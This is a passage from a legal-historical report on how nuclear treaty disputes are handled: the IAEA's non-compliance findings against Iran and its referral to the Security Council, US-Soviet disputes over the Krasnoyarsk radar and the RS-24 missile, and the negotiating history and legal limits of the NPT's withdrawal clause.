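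The second case began with the uranium traces. Western officials suspect that they come from a secret weapons programme that ran until 2003, which Iran denies, according to the Bangladeshi news agency UNB. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's repeated failures since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance. The date and wording come from Grossi's report of 13 November 2026, which Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). In a different resolution in June 2026, the Board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. Arms Control Today mistakenly dates the non-compliance finding to that month.

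Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the finding, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had pulled out all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

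Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September. Ten weeks later, on 20 November, the Board voted 19 to three, with 12 abstentions, to demand information and access, according to Dutch Caribbean News' *IAEA passes resolution demanding nuclear access from Iran; Tehran rejects*. Iran declared the Cairo agreement over in a letter the same day. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities.

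On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, almost 15 months after finding it in non-compliance. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution, which passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia, China and Niger voted against it. The 35th member could not vote because it was behind on its dues.

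The agency is most worried about the 440.9 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to up to 60 per cent before the attacks. Weapons use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, and the agency estimates that this amount, if enriched further, would be enough for ten bombs. It believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but it has not been able to check.

### Iran's objections

Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, called the resolution a "political tool", according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Iran also complained that the Board had voted instead of acting by consensus. That complaint has no legal force because the Statute provides for majority votes, but it shows how far the governors were from agreeing.

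Najafi's more serious argument is that the attacks made safe access "materially impossible". Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported that he added in November that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reversed cause and effect. According to The Jerusalem Post, Grossi replied to the safety argument that inspectors had kept working in Ukraine, a worse and more constant war zone. Iran has allowed some inspections at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, but it has kept inspectors away from other sites that were not bombed.

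Iran's argument is stronger against the agency's present doubts than against the original finding, which the Board adopted before the bombing began. On 13 November 2026 the agency reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That wording closely follows paragraph 19. But Fisher and Mayhew warned in 2023 that this test is too broad to define non-compliance, because the agency would also fail to verify material in a country where war kept its inspectors out. The agency acknowledges that the attacks created "an unprecedented situation".

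Arbitrators could usefully decide whether an armed attack on a safeguarded plant excuses a state, even temporarily, from letting inspectors in. If Iran or the agency asked a tribunal only that question, the exemption for Board findings might not apply. The other side would surely argue that the question was part of the same dispute over those findings.

Russia, China and Iran said jointly that the referral "lacks a legal basis". This is a claim about the Statute, and Article XVII seems to allow a court to test it, for instance in a suit against one of the governments that voted for the referral.

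The case stalled at the Security Council, as nearly everyone had expected. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have extended the mandate of the Council's expert panel on the Iran sanctions (Press TV, *Russia, China veto US backed anti-Iran resolution at UN Security Council*, 2026). The General Assembly met on 1 October to discuss the veto (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026), but it cannot override one.

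Russia and China also maintain that the Council should no longer be dealing with Iran. In the United Nations transcript *Non-proliferation*, the Chinese delegate argues that the resolution behind the 2015 agreement expired on 18 October 2025, ending the Council's consideration of the issue. Both governments voted against the agenda for a briefing by Grossi on 27 October, but permanent members cannot veto procedural votes. The agenda passed by 11 votes to two, and Grossi gave his briefing. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, had called the referral "an exercise in futility".

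*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that at the Board's quarterly meeting on 19 November, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". Inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, has said Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic settlement.

### The bills to leave

Iranian lawmakers, meanwhile, pushed a bill in the spring of 2026 that would have declared Iran's exit from the treaty, repealed the 2015 law that put the nuclear agreement into effect and endorsed nuclear cooperation with friendly states, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. Ebrahim Rezaei, a spokesman for parliament's national security committee, called continued membership "meaningless" because it had not protected Iran from attack. He said Iran's policy of not seeking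 nuclear weapons had not changed.

Lawmakers sent a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board on 20 September, 11 days after the referral, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the government to consider leaving. *Законопроекты уже готовы*, in the Russian newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda, also reports that the foreign ministry confirmed the debate but said that Iran remained a party, and that the Kremlin does not want it to leave. On 23 November the committee's chairman, Ebrahim Azizi, said that parliament would pass a bill quickly once the country's leadership had decided, according to TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

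Leaving the treaty would also remove the legal basis for inspections. Under paragraph 26 of INFCIRC/153, a safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state remains a party to the NPT. Iran could therefore escape the Board's demands after three months' notice, as North Korea tried to do, although the earlier finding would remain on record.

### Five states that nobody inspects

The IAEA wrote INFCIRC/153 for agreements with states that do not have nuclear weapons. It wrote no equivalent for checking compliance with Article VI, which commits every party "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. No board can find the five recognised nuclear powers in breach of that article.

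Even the meaning of the duty in Article VI is in dispute. In 1996 the ICJ advised the General Assembly that states must pursue disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion. *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007), an article by an American official, argues that the Court was wrong because the treaty's drafters wrote firm commands elsewhere but chose the word "pursue" here. It adds that nobody had asked the Court about Article VI and that advisory opinions do not bind states.

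The negotiating history supports the article's reading. India and the United Arab Republic (Egypt) wanted to tie the treaty to actual disarmament, but the United States and the Soviet Union refused. Mexico then proposed the phrase about good faith along with a list of specific goals, and the final text kept the phrase but dropped the list. The American negotiator Gerard Smith said that Article VI "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement".

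That may well be the better reading of the words, but it does not settle whether a government that avoids negotiations altogether is acting in good faith. The article calls the American record on Article VI "excellent". In May 2026, an Iranian delegate called the refusal of the United States, Britain and France to give up their arsenals a "manifest violation". Both judgments were made on behalf of governments with a stake in the answer.

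The Marshall Islands came closest to getting a court to decide, but in October 2016 the ICJ dismissed the three cases that had gone forward, against Britain, India and Pakistan, because it found no existing legal dispute. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it. The court reasoned that the Marshall Islands had not made its complaint clear enough beforehand for Britain to know the two governments disagreed.

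A government could have avoided that problem by sending a letter before suing. In February 2017 Britain largely closed off this option by changing its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction to exclude cases about nuclear disarmament unless the other four recognised nuclear powers also consented and took part. The Court can still give advisory opinions, as it did in 1996. Dunworth considers these a form of judicial dispute resolution, which seems generous, since no state has to obey them.

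### The review conferences

Article VI is left to a conference of all the treaty's parties, which normally meets every five years to review how they are carrying it out. The conference works by consensus, so an accused state can block any criticism of itself, as it could in the consultative commissions.

The 2026 review conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the failure mainly to a line in the final draft stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on the line. Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the document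 forward. The 2015 conference failed because of a dispute over a Middle East conference, and the 2022 conference because of one over a Ukrainian nuclear plant.

Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear powers, though they argued about a great deal in New York, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that references to a successor to New START, to no first use of nuclear weapons and to criticism of expanding arsenals were among those removed or weakened. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters afterwards that nuclear powers were wrong to assume that other countries would keep their promises if the nuclear powers did not keep their own.

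The draft contained one modest check on Article VI. It would have required the nuclear powers to discuss their national reports on the treaty in person with the other members at the next review conference. The draft was not adopted, and the next conference is not due until 2031.

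## How did Washington and Moscow settle earlier disputes?

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, took complaints about their nuclear treaties to commissions made up of their own officials. They had no board of governors to vote on breaches. Through the commissions or alongside them, the two governments settled a dispute over a Siberian radar in 1989 and another over a Russian missile in 2007, without an outside ruling.

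### Two delegations in Geneva

Washington and Moscow had four bodies for handling arms control disputes. The Standing Consultative Commission dealt with the 1972 SALT agreements, the Special Verification Commission with the INF Treaty, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission with START, and the Bilateral Consultative Commission with New START.

The SALT commission, formally the Standing Consultative Commission, set the pattern for settling disputes. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972) that created it gave each government a commissioner, a deputy and whatever staff they needed. The two sides met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. Under its regulations, the commissioners took turns as chair, and neither could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

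The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), a short official description, says the privacy of the commission's exchanges made them more frank. The American delegates worked from instructions the president had approved. In its first three sessions, the commission wrote the procedures for dismantling missile launchers and defences above the treaty limits.

If the delegates disagreed, they could keep discussing the question or pass it up to foreign ministers and presidents. After that, a government could put up with the suspected breach, build up its own forces or leave the treaty.

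START's negotiators tried to make stalling harder by letting either side call a meeting and requiring the other to reply within 14 days. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, an American government commentary, explains that the Soviets had previously resisted holding a session of the INF commission on a single issue. For an urgent concern, a state could call a special session of up to 30 days and ask to visit the suspicious site, but the other state could refuse. Under the *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, as the parties revised it after the Soviet Union broke up, an agreement needed every party's consent to take effect, although 30 days' silence normally counted as consent.

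### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed each country to build new radars for warning of a missile attack only on the edge of its own territory, facing outward. A large radar deep inside the country might also guide interceptors for a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned. These radars took five to seven years to build and could not be hidden from satellites, so the other side should have had years of warning of a forbidden one. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation, describes a gap in this rule, which did not cover radars for tracking objects in space. American negotiators had asked for a right to approve large radars built for other purposes, and then for advance notice of them, but the Soviets refused both.

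In July 1983 American intelligence found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across about 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory.

Former Soviet officials later said that the radar was meant to close a gap in their early-warning network. They had considered a legal site at Norilsk, in the far north, but building there would have been difficult and expensive. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) quotes two former Soviet arms control experts, who wrote that "the economic rationale proved the determining factor". The former officials said the government knew that the Krasnoyarsk site would break the treaty but expected Washington to treat this as a technical matter.

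The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar was a violation, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The Soviet delegation replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and that nobody could judge its compliance until it was operating. But it faced the horizon, whereas a dedicated space-tracking radar would point upward. Soviet delegates eventually conceded in the commission that the radar would be poorly suited to tracking objects in space.

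Washington also had a political reason to accuse Moscow of a breach. President Reagan had just announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to defend the whole United States against missiles, which was itself incompatible with the ABM Treaty. Podvig and Woolf note that the accusation helped the administration answer the plan's critics.

Moscow responded with a complaint about two American warning radars, at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. The *Soviet Statement in Connection with the Third Review of the Treaty* (1988) argued that the treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of a country's own territory, and that Thule was not on the edge of American territory. The United States replied that it was only modernising radars the treaty had allowed to stay. Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint had some technical merit.

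In 1987 the Soviet government let three members of the US Congress visit the Krasnoyarsk site, hoping to show that the radar was for tracking satellites. The visitors thought it was poorly suited to either that or directing a missile defence. They noted that its location and orientation conflicted with the treaty, but argued that an unfinished radar was not yet a violation. The Reagan administration disagreed, because waiting until the radar worked would have used up the years of warning that the rule was meant to provide.

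That November, six senior Soviet officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, signed an internal memorandum, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*. They suggested halting work at Krasnoyarsk if the Americans halted theirs in Britain and agreed to talks about their radars. As a last resort, they proposed dismantling the Krasnoyarsk equipment if both countries agreed not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years.

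Viktor Karpov, the Soviet deputy commissioner in 1976, made a similar offer in public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Washington found it unacceptable, partly because removing the equipment would leave the buildings standing. In 1986 Reagan had proposed a ten-year promise not to withdraw from the treaty, but in May 1988 he told the Soviets he could not agree to one until they corrected their violations. After a formal review of the treaty in August 1988, the United States (1988) said that even a complete halt to construction would not be enough, and that it could not conclude a START agreement while the radar existed. The Soviet delegation complained that the Americans wanted it to dismantle a station "which does not yet exist".

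In September 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote to President George H. W. Bush that he would dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He implied that the military had misled the country's leaders about it. Koch and colleagues do not believe him, because he had signed the 1987 memorandum and the Americans had been raising the issue of the radar with him for years.

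The Soviet Union began dismantling the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1990. In 1992 the United States agreed in principle to let Russia turn what was left into a furniture factory, and by early 1993 workers had cut the 19-storey receiver building down to five storeys. Shevardnadze had argued that admitting the radar violated the ABM Treaty gave Moscow a moral right to an answer about the radars at Thule and Fylingdales, but Moscow never won a concession on either.

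### A missile with a red box

START barred each side from increasing the number of warheads on an existing type of missile. It also required any new type to differ substantially from the old ones, so that a government could not add warheads to a missile and just rename it. Podvig and Woolf think Russia in effect did this with the RS-24.

In the early 2000s Russia was retiring old missiles that carried several warheads each. The only replacement in production, the Topol-M, carried one, so the number of warheads on Russia's land-based missiles was going to fall steeply. In 2007 Russia tested a Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Normally this would have been a violation. It also mattered more militarily than the Siberian radar, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it otherwise could not have.

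The United States apparently made a political decision not to accuse Russia, and the START commission found a way to fit the RS-24 missile into the treaty. START normally required a new type of missile to have visible differences, related to how it worked, that let inspectors recognise it. The RS-24 had none because it was essentially identical to the Topol-M. The test launcher needed only new cabling and boxes of equipment to fire it.

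The U.S. Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Conversion Procedures and the Manner of Accountability* (2007) records the solution in statements that the two governments exchanged on 5 December 2007. American inspectors monitored the gate of the Votkinsk factory, where Russia built the RS-24 missile. Russia declared that each missile would leave the factory in a canister with a removable front section painted red and a four-digit number on its left side. It would also paint a mark on the converted test launcher and give the Americans a photograph of it. With these measures, the United States accepted that its existing checks at the gate were sufficient.

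Russia's statement called the red section and the number "external and functional differences", although both were only paint. Inspectors could now tell the two missiles apart, but the agreement did not settle whether Russia had been entitled to add the warheads. By all indications, both governments knew that the missile could count as a violation. START was due to expire in two years, which may have made Washington less inclined to fight over the issue.

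### Why these disputes were settled

Podvig and Woolf conclude that settlement is easier when both governments agree on the facts, the treaty is detailed enough to guide the discussion, and their leaders want arms control to continue. They consider the leaders' commitment the most important. In the later dispute over the 9M729 missile, the two governments never agreed on the facts.

The position of the Krasnoyarsk radar and the wording of the ABM Treaty did not change between 1983 and 1989, but the Soviet leadership did. Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West, lower military spending and a START agreement, and American officials reportedly warned that the Senate might reject START if the radar dispute was not resolved.

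The clear rule and the visible evidence still left Moscow without a good defence. Paul Warnke and Robert McNamara, both prominent American supporters of arms control, called the radar a violation, so the Soviet government could not easily dismiss the charge as propaganda from the treaty's opponents.

The RS-24 case is weaker evidence for the value of clear rules. START's rule was clear enough, but the two governments worked around it because neither wanted a quarrel. Podvig and Woolf warn that very rigid terms can make compromise harder. They also chose their cases as illustrations and left out the disputes that Moscow raised. The unresolved complaint about Thule and Fylingdales suggests that consultation worked less well when the United States was accused.

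### Six years of delay

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, complained in 1985 that the SALT commission was "a diplomatic carpet" under which Soviet violations "have been continuously swept". Koch and colleagues also criticise the commission, calling its talks on the Krasnoyarsk radar "largely pro forma, with no discernible impact on the outcome", because the delegates had no authority to depart from their governments' positions. In their view, the Soviet Union gave way because Washington insisted for more than six years that the radar be dismantled, and because Gorbachev came to power.

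The Soviet memorandum of 1987 gives the critics some support. Its signatories advised against discussing the other American accusations at the coming summit and suggested sending them to the commission instead. These accusations included the charge that Moscow was preparing a nationwide missile defence.

The Reagan administration did little to make the commission useful, however. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, an opinion article, alleges that Weinberger ordered Ellis to use it only to accuse the Soviets, not to explore questionable practices with them. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, also finds that the administration played the commission down between 1981 and 1985, and that public charges of cheating made useful discussion harder. The commission could still handle smaller matters. During the Krasnoyarsk dispute, the two sides signed two "common understandings"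 there, one related to the ABM Treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*.

Koch and colleagues also criticise Washington for not carrying out its threats. In March 1987 Reagan told Congress that compliance with past agreements was "an essential prerequisite" for new ones, but he signed the INF Treaty nine months later. In 1988 officials in the Defense Department wanted to declare the radar a material breach, a possible step towards ending the ABM Treaty. The State Department objected, and Reagan never made the declaration. Podvig and Woolf think staying in the treaty helped protect the wider disarmament effort. The Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to dismantle the radar, and the treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States left for unrelated reasons.

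The National Institute's broader evidence comes from four cases: German rearmament after the First World War, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq's weapons programmes after 1991, and North Korea's nuclear programme. In all four, the agreements failed to prevent violations, and only the radar dispute ended with the violation corrected peacefully. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may be skewed because they chose only cases in which a state had broken its obligations.

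Koch and colleagues' other three cases are of little use for judging consultative commissions, because outside inspectors checked compliance in all three. Allied officers inspected Germany, which managed to halt almost all inspections in 1923. United Nations and IAEA inspectors worked in Iraq, and IAEA inspectors in North Korea. The one success was the dispute between two governments, and Koch and colleagues conclude that bilateral agreements are generally easier to enforce. America's allies doubted that the radar was a serious threat, and would probably not have insisted on its removal for six years if they had been parties to the treaty.

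The critics have a stronger case about delay. Delay did the United States little harm at Krasnoyarsk because the Soviet Union never finished the radar. If the violation had been a working weapon, Moscow could have kept it in service throughout the talks. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, after more than a decade of on-and-off negotiations.

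## What must a state do to withdraw?

Under the supreme-interests clause, a government that wants to leave a nuclear treaty must decide that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, notify the other parties, usually explain why, and wait out a notice period. It does not need anyone else to accept its reasons. American, British and Soviet negotiators worked out the clause in Moscow in July 1963 as part of the treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Americans had first asked for much stricter terms.

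### Five days in Moscow

The draft that the United States and Britain put forward in August 1962 listed the acceptable grounds for withdrawal. *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005) quotes two of them. A party could withdraw if another party had broken the treaty, or if a state outside the treaty had set off a nuclear explosion that might endanger the withdrawing party's security. A party could also ask for a conference of all the parties to "assess the significance of the situation". George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev helped negotiate the NPT, Bunn for the United States and Timerbaev for the Soviet Union.

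Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, wanted no withdrawal clause. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, reported in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* that Gromyko thought mentioning withdrawal would weaken the treaty in the public's eyes. Lord Hailsham, for Britain, agreed that it was hard to talk about divorce on entering a marriage, but he pointed out that both sides already had reasons for leaving in mind. Moscow had said it would reconsider the situation if France kept testing, and Washington was worried about China. Hailsham added that without a clause, a party might leave suddenly.

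Harriman insisted on a withdrawal clause because the treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. He offered a softer draft, which he and Fisher set out in *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*. A party could reconsider its position if another party broke the treaty or any other state carried out a forbidden test. It would have to consult the other parties first and give at least 60 days' notice. The notice would have to come between 60 and 120 days after the event, so that no government could use an old explosion as an excuse.

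Gromyko answered on 18 July with a Soviet text that referred only to "extraordinary circumstances". That day George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned President Kennedy that senators would think such a loose clause made the treaty illusory. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18*, Ball added that Moscow had given much the same justification for resuming tests in 1961.

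Harriman then asked for the words "nuclear explosion". Hailsham asked whether Gromyko would object to any mention of a nuclear event, even one that did not imply a violation. "Yes, indeed!" Gromyko replied, according to the State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*. Bunn and Timerbaev explain that he wanted to avoid any hint to China that the treaty was written with China's future actions in mind.

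Washington told Harriman to hold firm. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* suggested explaining to the Soviets the difference between a power to abandon a treaty and a right to withdraw from it. A state always has the power to leave when its supreme interests are at stake, but it can leave without breaching the treaty only if the treaty or general law gives it a right to withdraw. Without limits on that right, according to the telegram, either side could cancel "for any reason whatever".

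On 20 July Gromyko offered to add the words "related to the contents of the treaty", according to the State Department's *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20*. The next day senior American officials found the talks reasonably satisfactory. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963), John McCone, the head of the CIA, noted that he could accept the clause with 60 to 90 days' notice and preferred a shorter period. The final text, printed on 25 July in Hansard (1963), the record of the British parliament, set the notice period at three months.

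The Americans had won a requirement that a state's reason for withdrawing be related to the treaty's subject, but they had given up the list of grounds, the duty to consult, the deadline for acting on an event and the conference. Those provisions would have let other governments test a withdrawing state's claim. Without them, that state decides for itself whether its reason is related to the treaty's subject. Ball's objection therefore still applied to much of what Washington accepted.

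### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty added

The United States and the Soviet Union reused the clause when they drafted the NPT, with two additions. A party that leaves must also notify the UN Security Council, and its notice must include a statement of the extraordinary events.

Both additions met opposition. Brazil argued that the Council's job was to keep the peace and that the Council had no place in "the mechanism of withdrawal from any treaty". *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) reports that Romania thought the reasons were a matter for the withdrawing government alone. The American delegate replied that the Council ought to discuss a situation that could affect international peace. The Soviet delegate said the Council would do its work better if it heard the reasons directly from the withdrawing state.

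Egypt and Brazil tried unsuccessfully to change the grounds for withdrawal. Egypt wanted withdrawal to depend on a real event, such as a violation by another member, rather than on "absolute discretionary power". Brazil wanted broader grounds, proposing that a state could leave over circumstances that "may arise" and "may affect" its interests. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, mentioned the break-up of NATO and the outbreak of war as possible grounds, which mattered to West Germany and Italy because they relied on the alliance for protection.

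Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the negotiators were thinking about states that left in response to someone else's actions. The negotiators apparently gave little thought to unprovoked withdrawal.

### Who judges each phrase?

| Words in the NPT clause | What they require | Who can judge |
|---|---|---|
| "if it decides" | A decision by the leaving government | The leaving state |
| "extraordinary events" | Something outside the normal run of international relations | The leaving state |
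| "related to the subject matter" | A connection with nuclear weapons and their spread | The leaving state, though others can compare its claim with the treaty |
| "have jeopardized" | Harm that has already happened | The leaving state |
| "supreme interests" | Undefined, but lawyers usually take it to mean national security | The leaving state |
| Three months' notice to all parties and the Security Council | Letters and dates | Anyone |
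| A "statement of the extraordinary events" | An explanation in the notice | Anyone can see whether it exists, but the events are those the leaving state "regards" as harmful |

*Going, Going, Gone?* (Evans, 2021), a study of Iran's possible grounds for leaving the NPT, argues that an event can be extraordinary even if it was foreseeable. During the treaty's negotiation, many governments considered another member's violation a good reason to withdraw, although anyone who signs a treaty can foresee that somebody may break it. The tense of "have jeopardized" may also matter. The negotiators did not adopt Brazil's "may affect", so a government has a weaker case for withdrawing over a danger that might arise than over something that has already happened.

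A state that gives faulty notice may still have withdrawn. Evans and Joyner, in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, both follow the Japanese lawyer Masahiko Asada, who treats notice as a duty and not as a condition of leaving. Asada compares it with the duty to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council. A state that fails to report has broken a rule, but that does not make its self-defence unlawful. On this view, a state that leaves with faulty notice owes some form of reparation, at least in theory.

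The comparison works well for a missing letter or an incomplete statement, but less well for the waiting period. If a state could skip the three months and still be free of the treaty, the other members would lose the time the clause was meant to give them. Nielsen and Simpson are more cautious and call the consequences of a faulty exit uncertain.

### Good faith or an unfettered right

Joyner thinks the words "if it decides" leave the withdrawing state to apply the tests itself. Other governments and the Security Council may criticise its reasons but cannot overrule it. The only limit is the general duty to carry out treaties in good faith, which Joyner takes to mean being sincere and not using a pretext. Sims (1999), in *Withdrawal Clauses In Disarmament Treaties*, reads the clause the same way but dislikes the result, because the withdrawing state's judgement is final however "partial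 or faulty" it looks to everyone else.

Cohn (1989), in *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, argues that the clause must have limits that fit general international law. Cohn quotes the lawyer Egon Schwelb, who thought the negotiators could not have meant to replace the rule that treaties bind with an "unfettered right" to escape them. But Schwelb also accepted that each party interprets the clause for itself, as long as it does so in good faith. Joyner's position is similar, and the lawyers differ more in how much they expect good faith to achieve.

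Governments have claimed a broader right to withdraw than the lawyers have. Gromyko told Harriman in 1963 that nobody could restrict a state's right to leave. At the NPT review conference in 2005, an American official called withdrawal "a sovereign right". In a 2007 paper, the United States said that the treaty gave nobody the power to stop a withdrawal, even if other countries found the reasons "frivolous or improper".

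Bunn and Timerbaev object that this contradicts what the United States wanted when it negotiated the NPT. They see the right to withdraw as qualified, and say the withdrawing state must send its reasons to the Security Council so that the Council can judge them. If the Council decided that a withdrawal threatened peace, it could order the state to delay or to stay. The Council's wide powers over threats to peace come from the UN Charter, and Evans notes that the NPT does not give it the power to decide whether a withdrawing state has met the clause's conditions. Any permanent member could also veto the order.

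A court with jurisdiction can review a self-judging clause. In 2008 the International Court of Justice ruled on Djibouti's complaint that France had refused to hand over a criminal case file. A convention between them let either state refuse such help if it considered that helping would harm its essential interests. The Court held that France had to use that discretion in good faith. It accepted France's grounds for refusing but found that France had broken a separate duty to give reasons. Judges could examine withdrawal from a nuclear treaty in much the same way, but France had agreed to let the Court hear the case, and the nuclear treaties do not oblige any government to do so.

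### Three months, six months or a year

A notice period gives the other parties time to persuade the withdrawing state to stay or to prepare for its absence. The NPT and the 1963 test ban require three months' notice. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, which has not entered into force, requires six, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX*.

These notice periods are short. Sims notes that treaties outside arms control, where they allow withdrawal, commonly require a year's notice. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codified most treaty law, requires at least 12 months' notice. The leaving state must also show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it. The supreme-interests clause therefore makes a nuclear treaty easier to leave than it would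 be without a withdrawal clause.

Sims thinks the withdrawal clause survives because it reassures legislators and generals that they are not giving up a weapon permanently. President Clinton used it this way in August 1995, when he said he would be prepared, in consultation with Congress, to invoke the country's supreme interests and resume testing if his advisers could no longer certify a type of warhead critical to the American deterrent. Clinton was referring to a fault in an American weapon, which no other state would have caused.

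Some treaties also stop a state from leaving during a war. Withdrawal from the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines takes effect after six months, but a state that is then in an armed conflict stays bound until the conflict ends. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, has a similar rule with a 12-month notice period, along with the supreme-interests clause. Neither the NPT nor any of the US-Russian nuclear treaties restricts withdrawal during a war.

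The bar on withdrawing during a war is hard to keep because it applies when a government is most likely to want the weapon back. Ukraine could not complete a withdrawal from the landmine convention while it was fighting Russia, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead.

### Other legal ways out

The Vienna Convention sets general rules for ending or suspending treaties. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

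The rule on material breach is the most relevant of these to arms control. The convention defines a material breach as rejecting the treaty without legal justification, or violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. In a treaty with many members, the others can end it only if they all agree. A member especially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any member may suspend its own performance if one state's breach radically changes every member's position, as a secret arsenal could under a disarmament treaty.

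A fundamental change of circumstances is much harder to prove. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential reason for their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use this rule to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube.

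The parties can also agree to suspend a treaty, or one of them can suspend it in response to a material breach, as Russia claimed to do with New START. During a suspension, the parties must not do anything that would obstruct the treaty's resumption.

A state using the rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is supposed to notify the other parties in writing and, except in urgent cases, wait three months for objections. If a state objects and the dispute is not settled within a year, any party to it can ask the UN for a conciliation commission, whose report is not binding. When the Soviet Union joined the convention in 1986, it refused to accept conciliation unless every party to the dispute consented each time.

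If a treaty has a supreme-interests clause, that clause takes precedence over the general rules on withdrawal, because the Vienna Convention defers to a treaty's own terms. Lawyers disagree about how far states can still rely on the general rules. Nielsen and Simpson cite the view that they can still use them. Sims thinks the clause's main legal purpose is to restrain claims of changed circumstances by limiting which changes count.

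A government that leaves under the withdrawal clause also takes less legal risk than one that suspends a treaty over a breach, because it doesn't have to prove a violation. In 2019 the United States suspended the INF Treaty with immediate effect over Russia's 9M729 missile, and on the same day gave six months' notice under the clause. The withdrawal would probably have been lawful even if Washington had been wrong about the missile.

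### Who decides at home

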